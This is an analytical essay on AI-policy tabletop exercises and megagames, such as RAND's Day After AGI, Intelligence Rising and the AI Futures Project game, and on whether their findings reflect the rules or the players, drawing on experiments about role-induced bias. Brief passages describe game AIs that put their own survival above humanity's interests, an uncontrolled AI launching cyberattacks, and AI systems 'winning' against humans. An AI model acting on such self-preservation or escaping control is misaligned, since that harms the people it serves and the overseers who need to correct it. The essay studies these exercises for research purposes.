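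In RAND's exercise, nobody plays the president. The committee recommends a course of action, and the exercise ends without anyone accepting or rejecting it. The real committee also only advises the president, but disputes within a government often matter most when the president decides, as they did when Kennedy chose among divided advisers in 1962. RAND's players cannot try to win over the president, even privately after losing the argument in committee.

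Nobody plays China. The designers write the scenario in advance, so no rival can exploit a slow or contradictory answer in the first turn. As a result, delay, one of the main forms of bureaucratic friction, does the players very little harm.

RAND also supplies the options that players discuss, which are presented as the work of their fictional staffs. In 1962 the limited air strike ran into trouble at this stage, when Air Force planners were preparing the options. Players can also question an expert about the crisis. The facilitator has further influence as chair, because whoever leads the discussion has some control over which options the committee considers together.

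These choices suit RAND's purpose, because notetakers look for the judgments the discussion depended on, the capabilities players lacked and the plans they wished the government had already written. An exercise testing whether a cabinet could agree at all would need someone with the authority to overrule it.

RAND has used the format widely. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of another scenario, again with a simulated National Security Advisor and a recommendation to the president. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games in the series about economic disruption caused by AI.

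The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, includes the American president as a role in its exercise. The exercise builds on *AI 2027*, the group's scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. Goldman (2025), in *Why this former OpenAI researcher thinks it’s time to start gaming out*, describes a five-hour session for 12 people, with each half-hour round covering a few months. The American government roles also included the president's chief of staff and each branch of government. Other roles covered Taiwan, NATO, the leading Western AI company, its trailing competitors, the companies' safety teams, outside safety organisations, the public and press, and the AI systems themselves. The list of roles combines the Chinese government and China's AI companies into a single entry.

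If Congress and the courts are counted separately, there were at least thirteen roles for twelve people, so somebody probably held more than one. If one person plays both Congress and the courts, they are unlikely to strike down a law they have just passed.

The chief of staff is also an odd choice for a second seat in the White House, because the role serves the president and has little independent power. A defence secretary has forces, a budget and a department to protect. In this design, resistance to the president has to come mainly from Congress, the courts and the companies, whereas the eight-player Intelligence Rising put a potential opponent inside the executive.

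In *No Man's Land*, a game by the American venture capital firm Lux Capital, none of the eight main players controls the president. He is Chuck Branner, a television comedian who won the election by promising to replace every federal employee with AI within four years. According to Lux Capital, a real comedian, Jared Logan, played him in live play. The main players are a congressional liaison, a budget director, a defence official and the heads of five AI companies. They have to work around Branner's pledge, and because companies hold five of the eight seats, much of the bargaining is between the government and its possible suppliers.

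### Instructions and motives

An instruction can cancel the effect of giving players different roles. The *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation*, from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, has six American officials advise the president during a crisis near Taiwan. The deputy national security adviser chairs the meeting. The others are the deputy defence secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the deputy director of national intelligence, the deputy secretary of state and the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific. Chinese vessels are harassing an American carrier group, whose commander wants permission to use an AI defence system that has passed its tests but has never operated in a crisis. The system can fire with or without human approval, and is 25 to 30 per cent more effective when it does not have to wait for approval.

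Real officials could easily disagree about this request. The Indo-Pacific commander is responsible for the sailors, while the State Department would have to deal with Beijing if the system hit the wrong ship. The briefing prevents that dispute by telling players to cooperate because "this game is not about internal politics" or rivalry within or between the armed services. It also gives them the president's priorities in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis. The six can still disagree about facts and methods, but they share one ranking of goals, which is the defining feature of a unitary actor.

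The instruction makes sense because the simulation belongs to an academic research programme, and office politics would make its results harder to interpret. If a team refused to use the AI system, researchers could not easily tell whether the players distrusted the system or one another.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, used offices similar to those in Hoover's exercise for the opposite purpose in its own exercise, *Responding to the Unknown*. Players represented China and bodies such as the CIA and the State Department in a crisis over AGI. The organisers wanted them to cope with differing priorities and institutional blind spots.

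RAND's instructions fall between these two. Smith and colleagues ask for "light roleplay", in which players represent the interests and responsibilities of an office while "not being bound to them", and don't have to imitate anyone who has held the post. This freedom lets the organisers draw on what participants know, but it makes it unclear whether players disagree because of their offices or because, as experts, they hold different views about AI.

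*No Man's Land* gives its characters personal reasons to clash. The budget director joined Branner's campaign when its account held $247, and is deeply loyal to the pledge. The congressional liaison, nicknamed "The Machete", wants to restore Congress's power and resist presidential overreach. The defence official distrusts politicians but has vowed to consider the administration's proposals fairly. Company heads have histories too. One began campaigning for open-source software after federal investigators responded to a helpful report of a security flaw by pressing charges, which a court dismissed.

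These characters are closer than job descriptions to Allison's "players", who bring debts and temperaments to their posts. But Lux Capital has decided in advance where much of the friction will arise, so a quarrel between the budget director and the congressional liaison would be weak evidence about budget directors in general.

Giving a whole team the same goal can turn domestic politics into a shared handicap. In another game, each country's team gets a secret briefing titled *CLASSIFIED — TEAM EYES ONLY*. The Chinese team's version credits it with "centralized authority" and sets a win condition that includes matching American computing power. The American team's version lists the democratic process as a vulnerability, with a presidential election 18 months away. Everyone on the American team wants to manage that weakness, and nobody wants the president to lose the election, although in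 a real government half of Congress might.

Avin and colleagues took a looser approach in their early games. Players tried to bring about a world that suited their role's goals, within realistic limits. The designers also suggested that about one action in ten should be one the player thought had only a 10 per cent chance of happening. If players always chose the most likely action, the game would have far fewer surprises than real history.

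In the AI Futures Project's game, a dice roll determines the AI's motives. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, played the AI in the session that Goldman describes. By Adler's account, the roll produced an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. A designer could use the same method for politicians, perhaps rolling to decide whether a president cares most about re-election, military strength or safety. The players' own idea of a president would then have less influence on the game.

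### Empty seats

Almost none of these games include a safety regulator like the one in the takeover example. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) uses an exercise with a regulator among its seven roles, but every player's submissions follow a fixed script. In games with live players, the president or the government team usually handles regulation along with their other duties.

Leaving out the regulator can change the policy chosen as well as the argument. In the voting cycle, only the regulator ranked licensing first. Without it, both remaining offices would rather nationalise the company than license it, so neither has a reason to propose a licence. An observer of that game might conclude that governments must choose between owning companies and leaving them alone, when licensing dropped out because the game had no regulator.

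Only the AI Futures exercise gives courts their own role. Congress also appears in that exercise. In *No Man's Land*, Congress is represented by a liaison who can speak for its interests but cannot pass a law alone. In the four-team Intelligence Rising, the facilitator decides how much trouble legislators and judges cause.

Designers also split the United States among several players more often than they split China. The AI Futures exercise groups the Chinese government with its companies, and the Hoover and RAND exercises leave China's moves to the scenario, though the eight-player version of Intelligence Rising gave both countries the same two offices. If several players have to agree before the United States acts while one player decides for China, China will tend to look quicker and more consistent, even if its real government is just as divided as the American one.

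Ordinary people are the least well represented. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on powerful actors and neglected marginalised ones. The AI Futures exercise combines the public with the press, though the two often want different things.

*Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, by a game designer who tested D. Scott Phoenix's *The Endgame*, offers the boldest plan for filling these gaps. In *The Endgame*, a game for about 40 players, teams of three played OpenAI, the US government, "Capital" and "The Public", among others. The designer objects that this treats investors and citizens as if they acted like a state. A megagame, which brings together dozens of players in interacting teams, has enough people to represent these groups better.

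The proposal would give every member of a state or company team a fixed role. In a company, for example, the chief executive would allocate resources, the technology chief would train new models and the operations chief would deal with other companies. Investors would act as individuals, buying stakes in companies and gaining some control over them. Spectators could become the public and vote in elections, or individual players could lead labour, human rights or anti-AI movements. The designer considered having no victory conditions but decided that players need some way to win to enjoy the game. The other option is to give each faction its own conditions. Those conditions would matter as much as the roles, because a technology chief who wins only when the company wins has little reason to defy the chief executive.

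Games also need players who understand the roles they are given. Across RAND's four runs, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. The mix varied widely. All 11 people in the fourth run had government experience, compared with one of the 12 in the third. For Intelligence Rising, the groups that Gruetzemacher and colleagues list are mainly AI companies, think tanks, universities and training courses, and 21 of the 43 games took place in Britain, compared with seven in the United States. At least 39 of the games included someone with expert knowledge of AI, but a player can have that knowledge without knowing how a cabinet secretary protects a budget.

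In the table below, "own role" means at least one player represents the group. "Shared" means a player or team represents the group along with other parts of the same government. "Scripted" means the facilitator, a rule, a performer or the written scenario stands in for the group.

| Game | Leader | Security agencies | Regulator | Legislature | Courts | Companies | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
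| Intelligence Rising, eight players | Own role | Own role | None | None | None | Own role | Scripted |
| Intelligence Rising, four teams | Shared | Shared | Shared | Scripted | Scripted | Own role | Scripted |
| RAND's Day After AGI | None | Own role | None | None | None | None | None |
| AI Futures Project exercise | Own role | Shared | Shared | Own role | Own role | Own role | Own role, with the press |
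| *No Man's Land* | Scripted | Own role | None | Own role, through a liaison | None | Own role | Scripted |
| Hoover simulation | Scripted | Own role | None | None | None | None | None |
| *The Endgame*, as first played | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Own role | Own role |

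## What disputes and delays have appeared in play, and did the rules cause them?

The fullest record of play comes from the four-team version of Intelligence Rising. Teammates in that version win or lose together, so the record offers little evidence of quarrels between government offices, but it includes many examples of slow policy, disruptive elections and broken agreements. The designers have described the rules in enough detail to show where many of these came from.

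Most of the evidence comes from the facilitators' memories. Gruetzemacher and colleagues encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, describing the main events and ranking the prominence of 11 themes, including agreements, espionage and competition for researchers. Completed forms exist for only 17 of the 43 games. Alexander Saeri, the one author who had not run any of the games, gave each of the three facilitators the forms from their own sessions as a reminder. The three separately listed the patterns they remembered, then met to group their notes. They had been sharing lessons for years by then, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. They also rarely give numbers for how often something happened, using words such as "usually" or "in a few games" instead.

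### Why governments fell behind

In most games, the companies' AI advanced faster than governments could plan for or regulate it. Government players tended to respond to harms that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were automating jobs on a large scale, or were close to building the game's most advanced AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The facilitator tracks global stability on a ten-point scale that starts at 7. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' example, it had fallen to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

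The designers built the game so that, unless governments regulate early or invest in foresight, companies race ahead and generate "concerns", predefined harms attached to particular uses of AI that governments then have to deal with. The limit of two policy actions a turn adds to the pressure, because a government must use one to regulate a company's AI, while the company can advance it without using any. By the end of the fourth turn, the American team has had eight policy actions to cover eight years and two elections.

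The designers also made AI progress faster than their own median forecasts. They wanted players to consider that progress might be faster than expected, and a short timeline kept the geopolitics familiar. By 2024, to their chagrin, the faster version had proved more accurate. A result can therefore follow from a rule and still be accurate. But the accuracy of the game's technology does not show that real governments would respond to it as slowly as the players did.

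Players caused some of the delay themselves. Government teams often struggled to think of inventive regulation. Teams that acted firmly on AI safety early in the game sometimes drifted to other goals in later turns, though no rule required it.

Very little of this delay is bureaucratic friction. Two or three people with the same victory conditions ran short of actions and ideas, and no office held up another. These delays are therefore not evidence that bureaucracy slows AI policy, because the government in these games had no bureaucracy.

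The designers keep the list of players short because of what happened in early free-form games. When they added other teams, those with no AI research capacity and no authority over AI had little to do and seldom changed the outcome. That was predictable in a game where players act mainly through AI research and AI policy. The result is stronger evidence about outside groups than about a defence secretary or a regulator, who would have had some authority over AI.

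A set of exercises in Europe comes closer to showing delay among officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members while criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. The players had no agreed threshold for calling the situation a national crisis, and they spent time debating what was happening that they could have spent responding. They also had to consider acting against the developer, which would mean admitting a failure of oversight and turning against a national asset.

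The scenario created both difficulties by leaving the threshold undefined and making the government a backer of the company it might need to restrain. Exercises of this kind also consist mainly of discussion, so time spent debating is hard to interpret as delay. In a real cabinet, the minister who had funded FlowGPT might well have defended it against the minister responsible for protecting networks, but Shamir and colleagues describe the conflict of interest as facing the state as a whole.

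### Elections and new presidents

When a Republican president replaced a Democrat in Intelligence Rising, American policy usually changed abruptly, and the US team often broke with its earlier strategy in the following turn. Other states could no longer rely on American promises, and these games tended to end badly.

The election roll explains the change of president, but no rule requires the winner to abandon the previous president's agreements. The players chose to do that. They were usually the same two or three people who had made the agreements, and they now had to play someone from the other party. The facilitators found that even American players played the new role poorly at short notice.

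Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players portrayed Republican presidents in very different ways, and took this to reflect how uncertain the real outcome would be. That interpretation seems to overestimate what the players knew. The variation shows that they had different ideas about Republican presidents, which is evidence about real presidents only if the players knew a good deal about them. Participants were mostly young, educated and affluent people in Europe and North America. Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk.

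A comparison with elections in which a Democrat replaced a Republican would help identify why agreements suffered. The same dice roll decides those elections, and the players face the same abrupt change of role. If they did much less damage to agreements, the difficulty of switching roles could not be the main cause, and the players' beliefs about the two parties would be the more likely cause. The facilitators single out swings to the right but give no figures for either direction.

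The rules also help explain why American teams sometimes used their actions only to win the next election, because a government could raise its odds by improving the conditions that affected the roll. But the same people kept playing whoever won, so those who fought hard to keep a president in office were probably acting as they thought a president would.

AI became the decisive issue in a presidential election in only a small number of games, and then only near the end. The facilitators take this as a sign that populations adapt slowly. But nobody played the voters, and the facilitators decided how public opinion affected each election, so this finding largely reflects their own rulings.

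### Takeovers and weapons

American teams rarely nationalised a company outright. They usually waited until late in the game to try, and often ended up with a public–private partnership. Chinese teams took over companies more easily and more often.

The extra checks on American takeovers are the obvious cause. They were harder to pass because companies had often built up a great deal of soft power, the number that could decide a lawsuit, by the time the government moved against them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say American teams rarely invoked the Defense Production Act because of the companies' soft power and wealth. They describe the Act as letting federal agencies take control of firms' operations when national security depends on it.

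A check can also make takeovers rare by deterring teams from attempting them. A team with two actions will hesitate to use one on a roll it expects to lose. Counting failed attempts would therefore understate the rule's effect, and there is no published count of attempts or failures.

This difficulty affects the paper's conclusions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that China generally had more success coordinating the development of safe AI, in large part because its companies were easier to nationalise. They recommend that governments examine nationalisation early, and warn that it will be harder in the United States. The warning may be correct, but the 43 games add little support for it because they were played with those checks in place.

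Disputes over autonomous weapons came more from the players than from the rules. In many games, the US government asked a technology company to develop weapons that could select and attack targets by themselves. The company's team argued over the request and sometimes refused it. In quite a few games the company agreed in exchange for resources, and the work often went ahead in secret.

Under the rules, the government had a reason to ask a company to work on autonomous weapons, because these appear on the game's list of technologies and companies usually had more research capacity. The rules gave the company no reason to object, so the objection came from the players. In at least 25 of the games, more than half the participants worked in AI development or governance or were training to. People with that background would know that engineers have reservations about weapons work, and many may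 have shared them. This dispute inside a company is also the most clearly described dispute within any team in the published findings.

### Promises and pauses

Few games of Intelligence Rising produced an agreement to slow AI down or develop it jointly. When one did, at least one party usually broke it, typically a team with a lot of research capacity.

Here the facilitators could use an optional rule called a defection check. After the teams signed a treaty, the facilitators secretly asked each one whether it would comply or try to cheat. They also indicated how easy cheating would be, based on how much effort the teams had put into verification.

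Asking the question puts the idea of cheating in front of every team, including any that had not thought of it. Having more parties also makes a violation more likely. If a treaty has four parties, the two governments and two companies, and each independently has a 16 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is just over half. With only two parties, it is 29 per cent. Frequent violations are therefore consistent with players who keep their word most of the time. Judging how trustworthy the players were would require knowing what share of all the teams asked chose to cheat.

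Some evidence suggests that a prompt alone does not determine what players do. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay for safety reasons. No team took it, although players in some games had paused development earlier. By that point a rival was often close behind, and each team had victory conditions to meet. These pressures would have encouraged cheating even if nobody had asked about it.

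Teams also negotiated many agreements in a hurry near the end of the game, and some violations set off cyberattacks or military conflict in the last minutes of play. A real government would have to live with the consequences of cheating, but a team that cheats on the final turn has no later turn in which to face them.

The game can show only some of the ways agreements fail. No senate votes on the treaty, so a leader who signs in good faith cannot lose a ratification vote. What Putnam calls involuntary defection can happen mainly when an election brings in a president who drops the deal. Nearly every other failure will look like cheating, regardless of how common cheating and involuntary defection are in real negotiations.

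The AI Futures Project has handled domestic politics differently in some runs by assuming an unusually capable leader. In a version called Plan A, the American executive is more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect a real one to be, and leads an international agreement to pause development. Another, Optimal China, gives those qualities to China's leadership, while the other human players behave much as expected. According to someone who played one run of each, humans won easily in Plan A because the pause succeeded, and the AI systems won easily in Optimal China.

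The player attributed the difference mainly to bargaining power. The United States had far more computing power and more international influence. Under Plan A, it could probably win the race if talks failed, so China had reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. China could not even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support a counterproposal. In Optimal China, the Chinese government was worried but had nothing to offer the United States, which was ahead and did not want to stop. The scenario also began only about nine months before superhuman AI arrived, which left little time for diplomacy. Another person involved in the game thought China could still have bargained more boldly.

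Each version was run only once, and the AI player drew the AI's goals at random, so the results cannot establish much. A less dangerous AI might have rescued the humans in Optimal China. For the study of divided governments, the more serious limitation is that Plan A assumes a president who already wants a pause and is good at getting things done, which skips the step where friction would matter most. The run illustrates what such a president might negotiate abroad, but it offers little evidence about whether Congress, the agencies or the companies would allow it.

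The player described one internal struggle, at an American AI company, where it suddenly mattered who physically controlled the computers and who was writing the system prompt, the standing instructions an AI model receives before it starts work. Copies of the AI with different instructions also came into conflict with each other. The player described no comparable struggle inside either government.

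The speed of these games is also a fixed assumption. Adler says that in the run where he played the AI, its abilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Players had only half an hour for every few months of events, so a president who wanted to consult Congress properly would have had trouble finding the time.

### A steadier China

Players in Intelligence Rising usually portrayed China as more predictable than the United States and more consistent in reducing catastrophic risks. Chinese government teams put research capacity into AI safety, or had Tencent do so, and raised the subject with American companies. American companies went behind their government's back much more often than Chinese ones did.

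Players produced part of this pattern without being told to. The facilitators introduced China and its technology company as separate teams, but the two teams spent most turns around the same table, planning their actions together and in effect playing as one actor. American government players also sought out the companies, but had to spend the early turns persuading them to cooperate.

The rules contributed to the rest. China's leaders faced no roll that might replace them, and their takeovers needed no extra checks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the relevant game mechanic beside most of their findings. They list elections beside the instability of American policy, but nothing beside China's steadiness. Yet the absence of an election is also a feature of the rules, and it would make almost any team look more consistent.

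The players' knowledge probably mattered too. Most came from the United States and Europe and felt more comfortable portraying Western actors, though the facilitators doubt that this confidence made the portrayals accurate. A player who follows American politics can easily imagine a company defying the White House, but one who knows little about Chinese politics may not know what a Chinese company and its government would argue about, so cooperation is easier to act out.

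### Arguments over facts, or over who is in charge?

RAND's American exercises assign players to particular government offices, which should make disputes between agencies easier to find, but the disagreements in the published reports are mostly about facts and threats.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which players argued about who had carried out a cyberattack. The answer mattered because the possible culprits called for incompatible responses. If China was responsible, players wanted to act quickly to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait, but if the attacker was an AI that nobody controlled, they needed China's help to lock down networks before it spread. Some looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that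 might be compromised.

The scenario guaranteed this argument by withholding the attacker's identity until the second turn and inviting players to discuss it in the first.

In two of the runs, players discussed what to tell the public about the attack but reached no consensus. Some wanted civilians to help with defence, perhaps even by destroying machines that the AI might control. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment that the country needed to recover. The scenario created the emergency but did not require players to disagree about the role of civilians.

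*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a game that began with news of a $200 billion Chinese programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company announced that it had crossed what it considered the threshold for AGI, and asked for government support. Players disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who worried most about falling behind favoured speeding up American progress or obstructing China's, while those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

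The question arose because the scenario presented technical claims that the committee could not check, but the players' answers depended on what they already believed about AI. It is impossible to tell whether those beliefs were related to the offices they were playing, because the roleplay was light and a hawkish defence secretary may simply have been played by an analyst who already held hawkish views.

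Players who expected a lasting advantage also supported responses that the government could carry out only by short-circuiting its traditional processes. This is the closest the Two Moonshots findings come to bureaucratic friction, and players would have met that friction only later. No lawyer, budget office or congressional committee was in the room to slow them down, so they could recommend shortcuts freely. Players who had to answer to a legal department might have been less willing to do so.

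#### What the notes would have captured

RAND's notetakers listen for key issues, missing capabilities and missing "playbooks", or response plans, and analysts write the report from their notes. The reports do still record conflict. Smith and colleagues say the need for a judgment often appeared as tension or disagreement among the players.

But a notetaker following the scheme might have left out a dispute over authority. If the homeland security secretary and the commerce secretary had argued for 20 minutes over which of them could order companies to shut down their robots, the notetaker might have recorded only that the government needed a way to coordinate with companies and a plan for targeted shutdowns. Both needs appear in the Robot Insurgency report. They may well have come from a calm discussion, but readers have no way of knowing.

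The scheme works well for disputes that information can resolve. For example, a better way of tracing cyberattacks would have helped players who disagreed about who the attacker was. The scheme works less well when two officials know the same facts and both want to be in charge, because no capability or playbook on the list would necessarily make either back down. The lack of turf disputes in the reports is therefore weak evidence that there were none. There may still have been few, since the players had no budgets to protect and would not be working together after the game.

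RAND kept the approach in later work. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. Its key issues include whether AI fundamentally changes biological threats or only adds to them, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Another is the tension between security and scientific and commercial progress. In a real cabinet, that might set the defence department against the departments for health and commerce, but the report's summary describes a conflict between goals without assigning them to offices.

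The published findings cover a small part of the games played. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, totaling more than 1,400 hours of players' time, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. Girven expects RAND to eventually combine the lessons from different scenarios. If the notes identify each speaker, they could also show whether people in the same office tended to take the same side.

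### Which findings came from the rules?

No published figures show how often officials in the same government disagreed, which offices they represented or how long they took to reach a decision. Facilitators may have missed some disputes, since in online games of Intelligence Rising they had trouble keeping track of all the parallel video chats and private messages.

The findings can still be sorted by whether players could easily have produced a different result under the same rules. The sorting below is a judgment, and the people who ran the games might place some findings differently.

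| Finding | What the rules or scenario supplied | What players supplied | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies outrun governments | Fast AI progress, scarce policy actions, automatic "concerns" | Unimaginative policies | Mostly rules |
| US teams focus on elections | A regular roll that teams could influence | Willingness to spend actions on it | Cannot be told apart |
| New presidents abandon agreements | The change of president | The change of policy | Mostly players |
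| US takeovers are rare | Extra checks | Late attempts | Mostly rules |
| Companies resist weapons work | The government's need for their research | The objections and the deals | Mostly players |
| Parties break agreements | A secret offer to cheat, victory conditions | The decision to accept | Cannot be told apart |
| China's government and company plan together | Nothing | The whole arrangement | Players |
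| China is steadier over time | No elections, no takeover checks | A cautious portrayal | Cannot be told apart |
| European cabinets debate what counts as a crisis | No agreed threshold | The length of the debate | Mostly scenario |
| RAND's committees disagree about the attacker | The missing identity | Their guesses | Mostly scenario |
| RAND's committees disagree about a lasting lead | Claims that they could not check | Their beliefs about AI | Mostly players |
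| RAND reports few turf disputes | Light roleplay, three headings for notes | Unknown | Cannot be told apart |
| The US leads a successful pause in Plan A | A capable president who wants one | The terms of the deal | Mostly scenario |

An outcome that the players produced is not necessarily better evidence about governments than one written into the rules. The rules did not dictate that the Chinese teams would merge, but the merger may reflect only Western players' ideas about China.

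Small changes to the games would help show whether the rules or the players produced these findings. A facilitator could roll for a change of leadership in China as often as in the United States and see whether China still looked steadier. Teams that wanted to break a treaty could be required to spend one of their own secret policy actions on it, without being prompted. RAND's notetakers could record which office objected to a proposal, why it objected and how long the committee took to get past the objection.

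## Do people argue for whichever office they hold?

RAND's reports do not establish whether players argued for the interests of their assigned offices or for their own views. The saying "where you stand depends on where you sit" means that officials' positions depend on the office they hold. If this is right, and a facilitator had the players in the roles of defence secretary and regulator trade places, each would start making the other's arguments.

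Experimenters can assign positions at random, whereas historians must study officials whom presidents chose for their posts. With random assignment, people in different positions start out alike on average, so a large difference in their later judgments must come from the positions.

### Shading an estimate

Richard Cyert, James March and William Starbuck reported an early test of this kind in *Two Experiments on Bias and Conflict in Organizational Estimation* (1961). Participants estimated costs or sales. According to Avin and colleagues' summary, people with the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they were playing.

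The researchers suspected that estimators expect more blame for mistakes in one direction. Suppose a cost analyst thinks every figure from 80 to 120 is equally likely. If guessing too low brings three times as much blame as guessing too high by the same amount, the analyst should report 110, because the true cost has only a one-in-four chance of being higher. A sales analyst who expects the same range, but gets three times as much blame for guessing too high, should report 90. Their estimates differ by 20 even though they consider the same figures equally likely.

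A regulator and a defence secretary could disagree because the regulator would be blamed for an AI accident and the defence secretary for falling behind China. Neither has misread the evidence, and a president who knows what each of them fears can adjust for it. This is much harder if holding an office also changes what a person believes.

### Learning a side before or after reading the case

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, tested whether being assigned a role changes what people believe. In each pair of participants, one played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after an accident, and the other played the car driver being sued. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had read them. A judge had read the same material and awarded $30,560, but the players did not know this figure. Before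 negotiating, each player guessed the award, with a bonus for coming within $5,000, and named the settlement a neutral person would consider fair.

The players then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes, each submitted a bid. If the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. Otherwise, each player lost $5,000 in legal fees. Pairs that never settled received the judge's award and paid more in fees. Every $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar.

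Some pairs learned their sides before reading the testimony. Others read it, guessed the award and learned their sides just before negotiating. Autor (2006) explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* that the study was designed this way because people may find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

Of the pairs who knew their sides while reading, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who learned them afterwards. Both groups had the same money at stake, so a simple desire to win could not explain the difference. Once the researchers accounted for differences in how the players saw the case, the timing no longer seemed to matter. This suggests that knowing their side made players less likely to settle because it affected how they read the case.

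The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they learned their sides first, but the difference was much smaller, and a statistical analysis of the combined old and new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless consider the replication successful. They also found that the lower settlement rate could be explained entirely by players giving more weight to the legal arguments that helped them.

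In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) used the same case to look for a remedy. Their 49 pairs of business students all learned their sides before reading the case. Half the pairs then had to list the weaknesses in their own side's arguments.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average bidding rounds needed | 4.1 | 2.4 |
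| Average gap between the two guesses of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |

The second row matters for bureaucratic friction because it shows that a biased reading can cause delay even when the two sides eventually agree. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, found the same connection in simulated labour disputes, where strikes lasted longer when negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome were more biased. Giving negotiators more background information made the bias worse. A thick briefing book may therefore leave a cabinet more divided, since it gives each office more material to choose from.

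Simply warning people about the bias does not help. In earlier work that Babcock and colleagues describe, negotiators who learned about the bias expected it in their opponents but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

### Forty minutes as an advocate

*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) found that 40 minutes in a role was enough to change people's minds, so an office may do the same in a strategy game, which rarely lasts more than a day. Over six semesters, 391 law students argued an insider-trading case in groups of three. In each group, one student represented the government, one represented the defendant and one played a Supreme Court justice, with roles assigned essentially at random. Afterwards, the students predicted in an anonymous survey who would win.

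Half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 40 per cent of the justices and 20 per cent of the students who had argued for the defendant. The gap between the two sides was about the same for students who had learned their roles five days earlier as for those who had learned them in class, although the two groups also read different materials. Spamann points out that a gap of 30 percentage points would appear even if 70 per cent of the students were completely unbiased.

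Before answering, some students read a reminder that they had been advocates and should now respond as neutral observers. The reminder had no detectable effect, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one. RAND's instruction that players are not bound to their offices' interests may be similarly weak, but players hear it before the discussion and can use it when choosing what to argue.

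The effect also appears outside classrooms and laboratories. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 people from 58 countries at four international debating competitions. Debaters were randomly assigned to support or oppose a motion, such as one regretting free movement within the European Union, and had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, they estimated the chance that certain factual claims were true and the chance that their side would win most of the other debates in the round. Their own debate was excluded so that confidence in their own skill would not affect the second estimate.

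Debaters leaned towards their assigned side on both measures by about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average person and someone at the 60th percentile. They showed only weak signs of favouring their side when dividing money between charities. The average effect was 21 per cent of the average in earlier laboratory studies.

The effect was small but lasted through an hour of debate. Participants became aware of more arguments for the other side, yet the gap in their beliefs stayed about the same. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 did not clearly reduce it either. More experienced debaters were less biased about facts but just as confident in their side. The effect arose partly because debaters spent their preparation time looking for arguments they could use, then failed to allow for how one-sided that search had been.

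Schwardmann and colleagues also found that, on two of their three measures, debaters differed more by the side they were randomly assigned than by their political attitudes. An analyst who argues a hawkish line as defence secretary in a RAND exercise could therefore have held no such view before being given the role.

### An office is not a side

Unlike a lawyer or debater, who knows what they are supposed to argue, a player who becomes defence secretary does not automatically know whether the office favours nationalising an AI company. The player has to work that out from the briefing, knowledge of the real department or a general idea that defence officials are aggressive before they can start interpreting the evidence to fit the office's position.

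The experiments show how people treat evidence once they have a position to defend. They show much less about how a player decides what a defence secretary wants, which a designer can strongly influence. If the role sheet gives the defence secretary the goal of getting control of the company's models, the designer has supplied the position, and the player's biased reading of the evidence only makes it harder to give up. Without a stated goal, the player may take a position from films and newspapers.

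Leaders also respond to how advice is divided among their advisers. Christensen and Redd (2004) tested this in *Bureaucrats Versus the Ballot Box in Foreign Policy Decision Making* by making the participant the decision-maker. In some versions, a separate political adviser judged how each option would affect the leader's standing at home. In others, the advisers from government organisations included political judgments in their own advice. In both cases, participants rejected options that looked bad politically, whatever their other merits.

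Adding advisers from different organisations could change both the political judgments and the final choice, even if the person playing the president has the same goals throughout. RAND's exercise has advisers but no president, so it cannot show this effect.

### Do diplomats and defence officials want different things?

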